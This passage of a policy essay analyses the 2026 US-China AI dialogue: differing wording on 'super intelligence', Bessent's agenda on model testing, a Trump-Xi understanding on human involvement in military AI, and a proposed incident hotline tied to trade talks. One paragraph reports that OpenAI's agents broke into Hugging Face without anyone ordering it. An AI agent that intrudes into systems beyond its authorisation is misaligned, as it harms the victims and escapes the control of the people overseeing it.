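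ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is harmless in an announcement, but negotiators would have to agree which systems "super intelligence" covers before they could write a limit on it.

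Bessent described the agenda more fully in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgement. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds possible topics from his earlier remarks, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These are sensible starting subjects because neither government gains if a criminal group gets such weapons.

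Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The new understanding appears to cover much more than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

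How much more is unclear. Involvement could mean an officer approving each strike or approving the whole operation the day before, and Bessent did not define a "major" action. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which need not refer to weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, so *d* in the game is still close to zero.

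The understanding also resembles one of the assurances that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic, which weakens the argument that a limit on autonomous weapons is dangerous in itself. The government can still consistently accept such a limit from another head of state and reject it from a supplier, because the President kept control of the decision in Shenzhen.

Trump has not accepted wider rules. After the summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China, according to Frudd, but he told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role. A deal between the two countries may therefore be easier to reach than a global one.

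The incident channel could be the most useful result so far. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone ordering the attack. If similar agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether it was an accident or an American operation. A warning from Washington would not prove it was an accident, but it would give them a reason to wait and a way to check details.

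EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A state might also hesitate to report an accident if doing so would reveal a secret programme.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the next session was set for 27 November, as part of the trade talks. This gives the dialogue experienced negotiators who already know each other, but also exposes it to trade disputes. Bessent's department had helped write the rule on chips and rented computing power that came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals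 to the United States was due to expire later that month. An emergency channel would be safer with its own permanent staff, so that neither side could close it over a trade dispute.
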